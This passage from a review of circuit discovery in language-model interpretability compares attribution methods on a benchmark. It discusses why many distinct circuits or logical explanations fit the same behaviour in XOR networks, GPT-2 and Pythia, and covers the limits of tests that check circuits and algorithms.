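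If a method's circuits score 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the area under the curve is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. The circuit-model distance is 0.5 for the first set of circuits and 0 for the second. The distance is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

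The table shows some of the distances, along with the results of a test on a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. ARC is a set of school science questions. In the last column, 1 means that the method ranked all the edges of the known circuit above the others, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC (hard) | Finds the known circuit |
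|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The gradient methods do far better than random edges on every task, and random edges get nearly the same score for each model. This is encouraging for comparisons between models, since normalised AOPC did not equalise the scores of random rankings.

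The last column is less encouraging. Exact patching has the best distance on GPT-2 but does worse than chance at finding the known circuit. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors without ablating anything, find that circuit about as well as the gradient methods. But they do no better than random edges on the two Llama tasks in the table, though they beat random edges on Llama's other tasks. The columns come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples, so this is only weak evidence that a method can be good at reproducing a model's answers but bad at finding the parts that produce them, or the reverse.

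Later entries improved on these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that it helped to combine several methods and to filter out components whose effect was unstable.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

If either of two components can do a job alone, then each is a perfect circuit, and so are both together. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the perfect circuits in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed.

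They then assigned a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a circuit. XOR can mean "at least one input is 1, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, 536 assignments fitted each circuit. No network had only one explanation, and the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

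These numbers overstate the disagreement between explanations. The count did not require circuits to be as small as possible, so adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Networks trained on several logical operations at once also had fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could identify the indirect object with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time. After 20 such searches, 7,382 edges had appeared in at least one circuit, and only 11 had appeared in every circuit. They criticise benchmarks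 that reward small circuits, including the one by Mueller and colleagues, for assuming that smaller circuits converge on one essential core.

Their test is lenient, because a circuit only has to rank one name above the other to pass. Using another search method, they compared this requirement with a stricter one, that the circuit match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges under the lenient requirement and 34% under the strict one, so part of the variety comes from requiring the circuits to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour.

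The circuits also have more of a common core than their small overlap suggests. The 11 shared edges alone were over 90% accurate, and just three edges reached 86.7%. Chen and colleagues stress that none of the three is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. When the researchers excluded all three edges, they could no longer find a circuit above 80% for the whole task, though they could find good circuits for each of its two sentence patterns separately.

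### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Two circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models.

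The models seem to use much the same mechanism for rare and common words, even though the circuits found for rare words were larger and contained different edges. Edges found only with one group of words also helped with the other. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states could also be swapped between rare and common words. Much of the variation between circuits comes from the search, since repeating it with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits.

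To make sure that their tests could pick up a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, the tests correctly detected different mechanisms.

Many studies use a looser test that would have hidden all this. It keeps every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, not only the selected ones. If a circuit contains one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the test also keeps the other 99. Keeping these extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

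On other tasks, the mechanisms seem to differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, in three models. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. Perhaps changing a sentence's grammar requires a different computation, while replacing common words with rare ones does not. Testing each circuit on the other variant's inputs is a better way to judge whether the mechanisms differ than counting shared edges.

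Yavuz's second experiment shows a simpler source of multiple circuits. It used riddles with an intermediate step, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the right answer is "Scar" and the intermediate one is "Simba". Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they have when the question is only about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model rank the intermediate answer above the right one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

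A single mechanism could produce this result. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 2 logits and each of four neurons can reduce this by 1.2. Any two of them can then change the answer, so the four neurons form two separate "circuits". If the preference is 4 logits, changing the answer takes all four neurons, so there is no second circuit. Yavuz's results fit this account. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the preference was below 4 logits but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

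### What circuits give up and what they gain

Circuits depend on a network's structure, because they are made up of particular heads and layers that have no exact counterpart in another network. Even their sizes are hard to compare. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its graph has 10,009 edges and the smaller model's has 80,581. A circuit with 1% of the edges has about 100 edges in Pythia-1b and 806 in Pythia-410m, but the two would count as equally large in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

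The gain in faithfulness to the mechanism is less certain, because a circuit's recovery score is still based on the model's output. The score does add information that ordinary input tests lack, since the tester changes the network and sees what happens. That information is enough to tell the sum network from the difference network, but not to single out one of the 85 XOR circuits, because all of them pass.

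How much a circuit reveals also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for every example of six tasks in five models and kept the parts found in at least half of a task's examples. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, this shared set typically covered 88.6% of an example's circuit. But removing it hurt performance on its own task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did, so it mostly consisted of parts the model needs across tasks. When the parts were single neurons, the shared sets were much more specific to their tasks but typically covered only 3.9% of an example's circuit.

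The search method affected which circuit was found even more than the task did. Li and Subramani searched for circuits of heads and blocks with two methods, one based on integrated gradients and one based on LRP. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined parts, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A researcher comparing two models' circuits should therefore at least use the same search method for both, and repeat the comparison with another method.

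Describing the algorithm instead of the parts may recover some of the lost generality. Mueller and colleagues test such descriptions in the second half of their benchmark. Suppose a model adds numbers by carrying a 1. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42, while for 30 + 47 the carry is 0. If the network stores the carry in a particular location, copying that location's state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The location differs between networks, but "the model carries a 1" can be true of both a transformer and a recurrent network.

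This test goes beyond matching outputs because the explanation has to predict the result of a specific change inside the network. It would also distinguish the |x| networks, provided someone proposed the right two algorithms. But it does not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on their small network, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

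They see two ways to respond. If people want explanations in order to predict or control a model, having several correct ones may do no harm, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. If people want to know how the model really works, the tests must be stricter, for example by also requiring a reason for every part the explanation leaves out. An engineer who plans to remove part of a network can test the effect more directly by removing it and measuring the output.
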